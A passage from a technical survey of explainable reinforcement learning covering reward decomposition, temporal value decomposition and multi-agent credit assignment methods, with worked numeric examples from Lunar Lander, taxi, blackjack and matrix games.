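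The networks in this test were linear and had one input for each cell of the grid, which amounts to a table, so the experiment only checks the theorem in the setting where it already applies. It also doesn't show any advantage of drQ over drSARSA. The evidence for that comes from the theory and from cases like the strategy game.

HRA's problem does appear in larger worlds. Laroche and colleagues used a maze with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts, and gave each possible fruit position its own component. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained by HRA's rule went to the center of the maze and stopped there until a ghost came close. The center was a good starting point for every fruit, and each component assumed the agent would fetch its fruit next. With γ = 0.4, distant fruits counted for much less and the agent played nearly as well as possible. An agent that used drQ's rule also did well without the lower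 γ.

### Comparing two actions

A chart of component values can be long, and most of it may have no bearing on a particular choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues define two shorter explanations of why an agent prefers action a to action b. The reward difference explanation lists the differences

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b),

one for each type of reward. Positive differences are reasons for a, and negative ones are reasons for b. The minimal sufficient explanation then keeps only the reasons that are needed to account for the preference.

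Suppose that a delivery robot prefers a tunnel to a bridge, with these differences:

| Type of reward | Tunnel minus bridge |
|---|---|
| Time | +6 |
| Safety | +4 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Energy | −5 |
| Wear | −2 |

The tunnel is better by 4 in total. To find the minimal sufficient explanation, we go through four steps:

1. Add up the tunnel's disadvantages: 5 + 2 = 7.
2. Collect its advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 7. Time alone gives 6, which is too little, but time and safety give 10. These are the sufficient positive reasons.
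3. Remove the smallest of them, which leaves 10 − 4 = 6. This is the just-insufficient advantage.
4. Collect the disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 6. Energy alone gives 5, so wear has to be included, for a total of 7. These are the critical negative reasons.

The explanation is that the tunnel wins on time and safety, and that it needs both because it is worse on energy and wear. Only comfort drops out, so the saving is small. If wear were −0.5 instead of −2, the disadvantages would add up to 5.5, and time alone would outweigh them. The explanation would then be just time against energy. If the tunnel were better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues would leave both lists empty. (Their formula, taken literally, would still require one positive reason, because the advantages have to exceed a disadvantage of 0.)

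This suits a greedy agent, which ignores the size of the gap, because the minimal explanation likewise contains just enough to establish the order.

### Lunar Lander and the weight of shaping

In Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task, the agent controls a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. It receives a reward of 100 for landing safely, a penalty of 100 for crashing, and a small penalty for using fuel. The task also has shaping rewards for approaching the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with the legs. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave each of these rewards and penalties its own component.

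The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land reliably, but the reasons for their actions surprised the researchers. Close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine was mainly the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The landing and crash rewards had hardly any effect on the decision there or at most other points the researchers examined. This matters to a designer because the shaping rewards are only there to help the agent learn to land.

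Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every action value in a state, so its differences between actions would be exactly zero. If a chart shows large shaping differences that don't cancel out, either the shaping is not potential-based, and may change the best policy, or the learned components are inaccurate.

HRA's agent never learned to land. In one state shortly before a crash, it preferred firing no engine because this reduced the expected penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Crashing ends the episode, so the agent receives no further penalties. Some components also had huge positive values for rewards that can only be negative. The researchers traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive estimates early in training, which bootstrapping then amplified. The wrong sign can't be seen in the total value, because errors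 in different components can cancel.

### Components in actor-critic agents

In an agent such as SAC, component values show what the critic rewarded during training, not directly how the policy picks an action. MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe for adding components to many actor-critic methods:

1. Give the critic one output for each type of reward.
2. Train each output with the method's usual rule, but with only its own type of reward.
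3. Add up the outputs before using them to improve the policy.

All the outputs use the same next action, drawn from the current policy, so HRA's error doesn't arise. A mild form of drSARSA's mismatch remains because the critic learns values for a policy that chooses partly at random, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues evaluated their agents using the policy's average action.

SAC-D, a version of SAC that splits values by type of reward, treats the bonus for randomness as one more component, which separates the extra value of having several good actions from the reward the agent expects. It also has to change how SAC guards against overestimation. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Suppose that for two reward types one critic predicts 5 and −2, a total of 3, and the other 4 and 0, a total of 4. Taking the lower value for each type gives 4 and −2, a total of 2, which neither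 critic predicted. SAC-D instead takes both values from the critic with the lower total.

Even with this correction, learning many values at once can be unstable. On a four-legged walking task, SAC-D did much worse than SAC because episodes rarely ended early, and the critic made very large errors when they did. This was fixed by adding CAGrad, a technique that reduces the weight of components whose errors would outweigh the rest. Across eight simulated tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad slightly outperformed SAC. But it was much slower, running 26 training steps per second on a two-legged walking task with obstacles, compared with 174 for SAC and 142 for SAC-D alone.

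### Measuring a component's influence

A component can be large without affecting the decision, for example if its value is the same for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure influence. Ideally, this would mean training another agent without one type of reward and comparing the two agents' actions. Their cheaper version removes the component from the critic and compares how the total changes with the action:

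influenceᵢ = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, a)‖.

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, λ is a step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, which points where the value rises fastest. The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the formula simplifies to λ|wᵢ|‖∇Qᵢ(s, a)‖. A component's influence is therefore its weighted steepness at the action the agent chose.

This shortcut can be misleading. Suppose an action is a single number a and there are two components, −(a − 1)² and −10a². The first is highest at a = 1 and the second at a = 0. Their total is highest at a = 1/11, or about 0.09, where their slopes are equal and opposite, so both have the same influence. But removing the first would move the best action only from 0.09 to 0, while removing the second would move it to 1. Influence also measures only how strongly a component pushes the policy in the next training step.

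Designers can still learn a lot from splitting values by type of reward. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had also found with a different algorithm. On the walking task with obstacles, the reward for moving forward usually had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit or when it got stuck and stood still.

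Comparing each component with the rewards that followed also revealed a gap in the Lunar Lander agent's observations. After touchdown, its predictions of the landing reward stayed flat while the true return rose. The simulator waits many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic had no information about how close the reward was. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input for the time since the lander stopped moving, and the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.6 to 1.1.

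The most convincing result comes from an intervention on the walking task. Early in training, the penalty for falling had the most influence, and the critic predicted almost no reward for moving forward. This led MacGlashan and colleagues to suspect that the penalty was stopping the robot from trying to walk. They cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and over ten trials the robots made significantly more progress early on, as predicted. This supports an explanation of how training went, though it doesn't settle why the finished policy takes any particular step.

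MacGlashan and colleagues expect a weaker link between components and decisions for methods like PPO, which improve the policy mainly with the returns the agent received. The influence measure also needs a critic that estimates Q, so it can't be used with PPO's critic.

### Who chooses the parts

All of these methods need a reward that someone has already divided into types. If a game gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, there is nothing to split. When a reward can be divided, there are infinitely many ways to do it, as van Seijen and colleagues note, and the choice affects the explanation. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had recorded time as two types, driving time at +3.5 and waiting time at +2.5. The robot's totals and its choice would be the same. But safety (4) would move from second place to first among the sufficient positive reasons, followed by driving time (3.5), and wear would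 no longer be a critical negative reason, leaving only energy.

Some researchers have tried to automate the splitting of rewards into parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of the reward function and has it rewrite the code to return named parts. This works only if the code already contains recognizable parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) instead learns parts such that an agent pursuing one doesn't also earn the others. But learned parts come without names. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) learned parts for an Atari game in which a farmer hits a gopher and fills its holes. They had to check by hand which part corresponded to hitting the gopher.

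### What a component leaves out

Component values describe the agent's current policy, so we can't use them to predict what it would do after retraining with different weights. Suppose the designer doubles the weight of silver in the coin example. The value of waiting computed from the old components is still 0.9, because the old policy takes the gold coin afterwards. A retrained agent would take the silver coin, now worth 1.6, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44.

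A component shows which type of reward the agent expects but not how the agent will get it. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts for a short time. An agent heading for a pill might have a high ghost component, but someone who didn't know the rules couldn't tell from the chart that the pill makes the ghosts edible. The chart also doesn't show which part of the screen the prediction depends on, a gap that Lu and colleagues set out to fill in 2024. Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with another method of explanation.

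If a robot arm moves left and there are several objects on that side, its component values don't reveal which one it is going for. Larger actions reduce this problem, so Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, let a simulated arm choose a point in the camera image at which to pick something up. For each type of reward, the agent learns a Q-map, which assigns a value to every pixel. It adds the maps and picks the pixel with the highest total. Training follows drQ's rule. When grasping, the arm made the best choice 91% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary Q-learning, so splitting the reward did not hurt performance here.

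In one scene, the arm had to pick up cubes, not bowls, and preferred some colors to others. It chose a blue cube with a color value of 0.56 and a shape value of 0.52 over a red cube with 0.02 and 0.75. The difference in color value outweighs the difference in shape value, which explains the choice. But both objects are cubes, so it is odd that their shape values differ. The agent may have predicted that its grip on the blue cube was more likely to fail, or the estimate may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the component values.

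## Splitting values by time and by expected future

Like Q itself, a component value is a single sum, so it also hides when the rewards arrive. Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, these are the discounted rewards on each route:

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
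| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes yield 4 before discounting, and down is better only because three of its coins come sooner. A reader can't tell this from the two Q-values alone.

Several methods recover the missing detail. Some describe what will happen, and others describe what the agent has learned to expect, meaning the future steps its value estimate adds up. The two descriptions can differ because the estimate may be wrong.

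### What Q alone cannot reveal

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield use a small decision tree to show that different futures can have the same value. The agent moves left or right twice. Only the second move earns a reward, and rewards are not discounted.

| First move | Reward for then going left | Reward for then going right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 2 |

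Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state has a value of 2, whether the agent will go left twice or right twice. Yau and colleagues call this value ambiguity. According to their theorem, if several policies are equally good, no method can reliably work out the agent's expected future from its values after training.

The theorem's proof applies only to methods that use Q-values without information about where actions lead, such as guessing an agent's future from what earlier agents with similar Q-values did. Someone with the complete Q-table and a map of the tree can see that after a first move to the left, Q is 2 for left and 1 for right, so a greedy agent will go left again. They need the agent's tie-breaking rule only to predict the first move, where the Q-values are tied.

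Q-values for many goals can even reveal where actions lead. For each goal, the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′. If we know the rewards and values, only these probabilities are unknown. One goal gives a single equation for all of them, but enough different goals can give enough equations to solve for each one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports that the picture of the world implicit in agents' Q-values improves with the number of goals, the size of the network and the agent's performance.

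A simpler option is to run the policy in a simulator and record what happens. *TalkToAgent* splits Q-values over time in this way, which avoids retraining the agent. But the simulated outcomes can differ from what the agent learned to expect if the agent trained under other conditions, learned from unrepresentative data or used a biased learning rule.

### Recording expected visits during training

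Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected future while the agent learns. This method resembles the successor representation, which dates from 1993. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines the successor representation as the expected number of visits to each state after a given action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and summing the results gives Q. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the same counts give the policy's value under any other reward function.

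Yau and colleagues' version, the belief map H(s, a), has an entry for every pair of a state and an action. These are the maps for state 2 of the small world, with γ = 0.9 and entries that are always zero left out:

| Step | Expected visits after going down | Expected visits after going up | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Down from 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Down from 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
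| Down from 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1 |

Multiplying the maps by the rewards and adding up the results gives 0.9 and 0.729, the same Q-values as before. The maps also show that going up is worth less because the agent has to come back through state 2.

Q-learning moves Q(s, a) toward its target by a fraction η, the learning rate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η(r + γQ(s′, a*)),

where a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state. At the same moment, the method updates the belief map:

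H(s, a) ← (1 − η)H(s, a) + η(1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a*)).

Here 1ₛₐ is a map with a 1 for the current step and 0 everywhere else.

Let R be the table of rewards, and let H · R be the sum of the entries of H, each multiplied by its reward. If H and Q both start at zero, then H · R = Q at the start. If the equality holds before an update, it also holds afterward, because multiplying the update rule for H by R turns each H into the matching Q and 1ₛₐ into r, which gives the update rule for Q. The equality therefore holds throughout training. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action.

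The map therefore also describes an agent that is still learning. In the earlier example with η = ½, the estimate for state 2 was 0.225 after two walks to the reward, although the true value was 0.9. The belief map for going down from state 2 then has 0.225 for the final step, a quarter of the correct figure. A simulation would show only the agent walking to the reward.

However, the equality with Q is a weak check on the map, because entries without a reward don't affect it. In the small world, we could change every entry except the one for the final step and H · R would still equal Q. We can trust the other entries only because of how the method learned them. H breaks down Q, which the agent uses to choose actions, but the agent never uses H itself, so overwriting H wouldn't change its behavior.

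The proof doesn't carry over to DQN. Neural networks start with random weights, so H · R and Q disagree at first. Later updates needn't bring them into exact agreement, because the two networks make different approximation errors. In a taxi game, Yau and colleagues found that a DQN agent's maps were similar to a tabular agent's but fuzzier. They warn that such a map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to a DQN agent.

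### Belief maps in blackjack and other games

In blackjack, a player can draw another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"), and loses by going over 21 ("bust"). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In their example, the player's cards total 7 and the dealer has a 5. Hitting once is safe, since no single card can take 7 past 21.

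The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to eventually going bust after a hit. This lowers the value of hitting and explains why the agent sticks too early. Simulating the agent would not reveal the reason, because the simulated deck would deal cards at the true odds and an agent that sticks early goes bust less often.

The belief map can also be an accurate picture of what the agent knows but a wrong forecast of what will happen. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the physics is deterministic, so simulated runs from the same start always follow the same path. But the belief map spread the expected visits over many states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent saw positions and speeds only in coarse bins, so it couldn't distinguish starting points that led to different paths.

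In the taxi game, a tabular agent valued moving east at 7.71 and moving south at 7.08. The maps showed two different routes that Yau and colleagues describe as equally good. If so, the gap between the values was an estimation error. It would still be correct to say that the agent went east because east had the higher Q-value, but the agent would have had no good reason to prefer that route.

### Predicting rewards one step at a time

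Towers and colleagues propose temporal reward decomposition, which predicts when rewards will come but not where the agent will go. For each action, the network predicts the discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus one total for all later rewards. These predictions add up to Q for the same reason that reward components do, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum.

The method trains the network by shifting the next state's predictions back by one step. Suppose the drone takes its first step down and receives no reward. From its new position, the correct predictions are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. Discounting them once more and putting the reward of 0 in front gives a target of 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. When Towers and colleagues trained the network only on the sum of its predictions, it didn't learn the correct split, which makes sense because every split with the same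 sum fits equally well.

The method was tested by retraining existing DQN agents on Atari games. The new networks first learned from the old agents' stored experience, with a penalty for departing from the old policy, and then from playing the games. The table shows the scores with N = 25.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1324 | 1444 |
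| Ms. Pac-Man | 2433 | 2756 |

The retrained scores come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence that the split did no harm than that it helped. Training was about 10% slower. In Towers (2025), *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, retraining took about a tenth of the experience the original agents needed.

In one Space Invaders scene, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which matches how often it can hit an alien. The predictions were sharp for the next two hits and spread over several steps for later ones. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predictions for firing and for doing nothing differed only briefly, because firing brought a reward at once and waiting brought it slightly later. The Q-values alone would not show that the difference was brief, since a lasting disadvantage could produce the same small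 gap.

Because DQN training limits each Atari reward to between −1 and 1, Towers and colleagues read these predictions as probabilities of scoring. This reading is valid only if each reward is either 0 or 1 and the predictions are accurate. One of their predictions for Breakout is 1.03, which cannot be a probability.

If the retrained agent replaces the original, its predictions help determine its actions, because raising one of them raises Q. Timing has no further effect on the choice. If we moved the 3.26 for the chest from step 5 to step 1 without changing the sum, the drone would still go down. The agent doesn't compare reward times when it acts, so "it prefers earlier rewards" explains only how discounting produced the values.

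Towers also suggests using the retrained agent to explain the original one, because their Q-values are similar. This is weaker evidence about the original agent, since agents with similar Q-values can have different expected rewards, as the decision tree shows.

### Predicting the outcomes of a finished policy

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train separate predictors for a finished policy, leaving the agent unchanged. The predictors estimate what will happen at each later step if the agent takes a given action and then follows the policy. They can predict a reward or the probability of an event, such as picking up a passenger.

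Learning these outcomes directly would require data in which the policy itself chose every later action. To make use of more varied data, the method learns running totals. Let Gₖ(s, a) be the expected discounted total over the next k steps. Its training target is

o + γGₖ₋₁(s′, a′),

where o is the outcome just observed and a′ is the policy's choice in the next state. Subtracting Gₖ₋₁ from Gₖ and undoing the discount gives the expected outcome at step k alone.

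Each total depends only on a total over fewer steps, so an error in a total cannot feed back into that same total, as it can in ordinary bootstrapping. Once the one-step totals are right, the two-step totals can become right, and so on. Ruggeri and colleagues use this to prove that the totals converge when they are stored in a table, under much the same conditions as drQ's components do.

The test was a taxi game with fuel and traffic, in which each move has a 10% chance of failing but uses fuel anyway. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of picking up the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishing after 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would probably refuel first and not pick up the passenger until about step 18. The forecasts revealed a threshold in the policy that is hard to see from the action alone.

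In another state, the policy chose to go south despite about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east to refuel also carried a large risk of failure and took longer. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to adjust rewards. A designer who finds the risk unacceptable could increase the penalty for running out of fuel.

They also compared the predictions with exact values. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they concluded that the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors in a run averaged up to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and up to 0.78 for actions it rejected. An error of 0.78 in a probability could reverse an explanation of why the agent rejected an action.

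The forecast also stops after a fixed number of steps, k. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the part left out can be as large as γᵏ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and k = 30, this is about 74, while the largest possible value is 100. The omission matters less in tasks like the taxi game, which usually end before the forecast does.

Accurate predictors of this kind would not have explained the blackjack agent's mistake. The agent was cautious because its own estimates were false, but these predictors learn the true results of its policy from new data.

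### Choosing actions from named predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build the explanation into the Q-function. The designer names features of the future, such as engine use or damage to a base. One network predicts the discounted total of each feature, and a second network, the combining function C, turns those predictions into a value:

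Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a)).

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are types of reward and C adds them up.

The first network learns only to predict the features that follow under the agent's greedy policy, and only the second learns from the reward. If the first also learned from the reward, a prediction labeled "engine use" could come to represent anything that helped estimate Q.

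The predictions assume a policy, which itself depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that a tabular version still reaches the best policy if the training targets stay fixed for long enough between updates and the features are detailed enough to distinguish situations with different values. There is no such proof for the neural network version.

To explain why the agent preferred action a to action b, we have to divide the difference in their Q-values among the features. If C is a weighted sum, each feature's share is its weight times the difference in its prediction between the two actions. If C is some other function, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which replaces the weight with the average slope of C along a straight line from b's predictions to a's.

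For example, suppose C multiplies two predictions. They are 3 and 2 for action a, which gives a Q-value of 6, and 1 and 4 for action b, which gives 4. Along the line from b's predictions to a's, the average slope of C is 3 for the first prediction and 2 for the second. The first prediction is 2 higher for a, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The second is 2 lower, so it contributes 2 × (−2) = −4. The contributions add up to 2, the difference between the Q-values.

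Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the contributions add up in this way. But other divisions also add up. For example, changing the first prediction and then the second, instead of both together, would give contributions of 8 and −6. The straight line treats the features evenly, but it is a convention we chose rather than a fact about the agent.

The design didn't noticeably reduce performance on Cart Pole or Lunar Lander over ten training runs. Lin and colleagues also tried it on Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II with thousands of possible actions. With 17 features, the agent won nearly all its games against its training opponent. A DQN agent with the same layout but no training on the features consistently failed to learn.

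The explanations also revealed flaws in the agent's behavior. In Cart Pole, the agent correctly pushed the cart left when it was close to the right edge. In the mirror image of that state, the agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, toward the nearby edge. According to the explanation, its predictions about the pole's angle outweighed the danger of leaving the track.

In Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend. It bought a single building there and lost. It predicted that a larger purchase would protect the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training. They recommend training against more varied opponents but did not test whether this would fix the mistake.

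### Training, guarantees and scale

| Method | What needs training | What the theory guarantees | Size of the prediction for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | A map, alongside the agent from the start | H · R = Q throughout training, for tables that start at zero | One number for every state–action pair |
| Temporal reward decomposition | The agent's value network, from scratch or by retraining | The true expected rewards add up to Q | N + 1 numbers |
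| Temporal policy decomposition | Separate predictors, with the agent unchanged | Convergence to the policy's true outcomes, for tables | One number per step for each outcome |
| Embedded self-predictions | A new agent built around the chosen features | Contributions add up to the difference in Q; the best policy for tables with suitable features | One number per feature |

Overwriting the predictions can change the agent's action in embedded self-predictions and in temporal reward decomposition, if the retrained agent is the one that acts. It doesn't change the action in the other two methods. Of the four methods, only temporal policy decomposition can start from a finished policy without replacing it or repeating its training.

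Belief maps are the hardest to scale. With Cart Pole divided into 162 states, the belief network needed 648 outputs, compared with 2 for the DQN agent. A separate entry for every possible Atari screen would be infeasible. Temporal reward decomposition avoids this problem because its size depends on the number of time steps, and it has worked on Atari images. But if the next reward is more than N steps away, the last number contains the whole value, so the explanation is no more detailed than Q. Ruggeri and colleagues have tested their method only on the small taxi grid.

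Yau and colleagues suggest shrinking the belief map by recording visits to human concepts instead of states. A chess program could then explain a move by citing a pinned knight it expects later. As with embedded self-predictions, people would have to choose the concepts in advance, and the explanation could not include anything they had left out.

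## Splitting a team's value among its members

Several agents often share one reward. If two robots carry a table across a room, the reward may depend only on whether the table arrived. A designer who splits a reward by type has a separate record of each part, but a split by team member usually has to be learned from the total alone.

Methods for training teams split the team's action value, Qₜₒₜ, to make choosing actions practical. Qₜₒₜ depends on every agent's action, and ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Each agent also has to choose without seeing everything its teammates see. The usual solution is to build Qₜₒₜ from per-agent terms, where Qᵢ depends only on agent i's own observations and action. The agents learn together from the shared reward, and after training each agent takes the action with the highest Qᵢ.

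### From one team value to separate choices

This works only if the separate choices together make the best joint choice:

argmax Qₜₒₜ(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ)),

where argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this the Individual-Global-Max condition. Two widely used methods satisfy it by construction:

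- VDN (value-decomposition networks), from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, sets Qₜₒₜ = Q₁ + … + Qₙ. Each agent's action affects only its own term, so maximizing every term maximizes the sum.
- QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, passes the terms through a mixing network. The network's weights can change with the state but are never negative, so raising any Qᵢ can't lower Qₜₒₜ.

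Each agent picks the action for which its own term is highest, so the agents' terms pass the overwriting test. "Agent 1 did this because its own term was highest" is therefore a faithful explanation of behavior. The mixing network, however, is not used after training.

Each agent's term sometimes appears to reflect that agent's contribution to the team, but the method doesn't require a term to be the action value for any particular reward. In a game called Fetch, two players with a narrow view carry objects across a maze, and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off. In the run that Sunehag and colleagues plot, each player's term generally rose before that player's own pick-ups and drop-offs, although the reward never indicated who had earned it. But every reward in Fetch comes from one player's action, which suits splitting the team's value into a sum.

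### What an additive term averages

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what VDN's terms converge to in a single round of fitting. If the agents chose independently in the training data and tried every action, the best additive fit in a state is

Qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average target when agent i takes aᵢ) − (n − 1)/n × (average target overall) + wᵢ.

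The targets are those of Q-learning, the averages are over the teammates' actions in the data, and the offsets wᵢ can be any numbers that sum to zero.

The agents' terms can't be compared with each other, because the offsets can shift value between them. Adding 100 to all of agent 1's terms and subtracting 100 from all of agent 2's leaves the team value and both agents' choices unchanged. Even with the offsets at zero, an agent that contributes nothing can still be given part of the team value. Suppose agent 1's two actions, equally common in the data, earn 10 and 0, and nothing agent 2 does matters. The average is then 5 whatever agent 2 does, so its term is always 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, even though the team would earn just as much without it.

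### A good action with a bad value

Son and colleagues use a small game to show how far an agent's term can be from the value of good teamwork. Two agents each choose action 1, 2 or 3. The payoff is 8 if both choose action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

If all nine pairs are equally common in the data, action 1 has an average payoff of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33. Actions 2 and 3 average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. Subtracting half of the overall average from each action's average gives each agent a term of −3.11 for action 1 and −1.78 for actions 2 and 3. The table compares the sums of the two agents' terms with the values that two other methods learned when Son and colleagues trained them on random play.

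| Who chooses action 1 | Payoff | Best additive fit | Trained QMIX | Sum of trained QTRAN terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | −6.2 | −8.1 | 8.0 |
| Only agent 1 | −12 | −4.9 | −8.1 | 6.1 |
| Only agent 2 | −12 | −4.9 | −8.1 | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0 | −3.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The additive fit ranks the best pair last. Son and colleagues trained VDN agents whose learned values came close to this fit. The agents chose actions 3 and 2, for a payoff of 0. Their terms correctly explain why they avoid action 1, but it would be wrong to conclude that action 1 is bad for the team. The trained terms also differ between the agents, averaging −1.4 for one and −2.6 for the other, although the game treats both agents alike.

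A change in the data can reverse the ranking. If each agent chooses action 1 with probability p, that action's average payoff is 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12, while the other actions average −12p. Action 1 has the higher average when p exceeds 3/8, slightly more than the 1/3 of random play. At p = 1/2 the averages are −2 and −6, and VDN would select the best pair. VDN's terms measure how well an action did with the teammates' past behavior, which may differ considerably from how well it does with their best response.

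QMIX can't reproduce this game either. Action 1 is better than action 2 when the teammate chooses action 1 and worse when the teammate chooses action 2, but a monotonic mixture has to rank an agent's actions the same way in both cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the Individual-Global-Max condition can still hold here, since it only requires each agent's term to be highest for action 1. A similar problem occurs in maintenance. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies components that back each other up, where a repair may be worthwhile only if the other agent doesn't repair its component.

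Monotonicity, which Son and colleagues blame for QMIX's wrong choice, can't be the whole reason for it. A monotonic mixture could assign 8 to the best pair and −6 to every other pair. Its total squared error would be 8 × 6² = 288, while the solution in the table, with −8 for every pair that includes action 1, has an error of 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. The trained network therefore missed a better fit that would have led to the right choice. Normal training, which explores less, can make such a mistake harder to correct. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each error by how often the current policy picks that joint action, so once a team has stopped choosing action 1, errors in that action's value have little effect on training.

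QTRAN, Son and colleagues' own method, learns an unrestricted team value alongside the terms. When the agents can see the full state, the terms must add up to the team value for the joint action the agents would choose, and to at least the team value for every other joint action. In the matrix game, this leads to the right choice. But if agent 2 had switched to action 2, the terms would add up to 6.1, while the true value is −12. The method also scales poorly. Rashid and colleagues report weak results on StarCraft battles, where enforcing the exact requirement takes too much computation and training only approximates it.

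### Replacing one agent's action

A more direct way to define a contribution is to change what one agent does and see how the team's value changes. An older technique, difference rewards, replaces the agent's action with a default chosen by the designer. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), from Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoids having to choose a default. Its critic estimates Q for the full joint action, and agent i's credit is

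Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′ᵢ).

COMA sums over all of the agent's possible actions, weighting each by the probability that the agent's current policy would choose it. The result therefore represents the agent acting as it usually does while its teammates' actions at that step stay fixed, rather than the agent being absent.

In the matrix game, suppose both agents choose at random and both pick action 1. Agent 1's baseline is (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, so its credit is 8 + 5.33 = 13.33. If its teammate had picked action 2, the baseline would be −4 and the credit for action 1 would be −12 + 4 = −8. COMA's credit for action 1 therefore depends on the teammate's action, unlike VDN's. Averaged over the teammate's random choices, though, the credit for action 1 is −0.89, so early training still pushes the agents away from it.

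These credits don't add up to the team's value either. The two agents get 13.33 each for a payoff of 8. If they later learn to choose action 1 every time, each agent's baseline becomes 8 and its credit falls to 0, even though the team's payoff would drop to −12 if either agent did something else. COMA's credit measures whether an action was better than what the agent usually does, which is useful for training but is a poor measure of how much a reliable agent contributes. Like PPO's critic, COMA's critic isn't used after training, so the credits can help explain only how a policy developed.

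*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a removal test to teams of language-model agents. It masks one agent's part of a recorded run, keeps everything else, and credits the agent with the drop in reward. This assumes that the other agents wouldn't have acted differently without it. Redundancy is also a problem, because if two agents each find the answer, removing either one leaves the reward unchanged and both get zero credit.

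### Averaging over who is already there

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, handles redundancy better. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in value when it joins, averaged over every possible order. With two agents and v for the value of a group,

credit of agent 1 = ½ [v(1) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(both) − v(2)].

If either agent alone can earn 1 and both together also earn 1, each gets ½. The credits always add up to the difference between the full team's value and the empty team's. The cost is that ten agents form 1,024 possible groups. (Beechey and colleagues apply the same formula to features of an observation instead of agents.)

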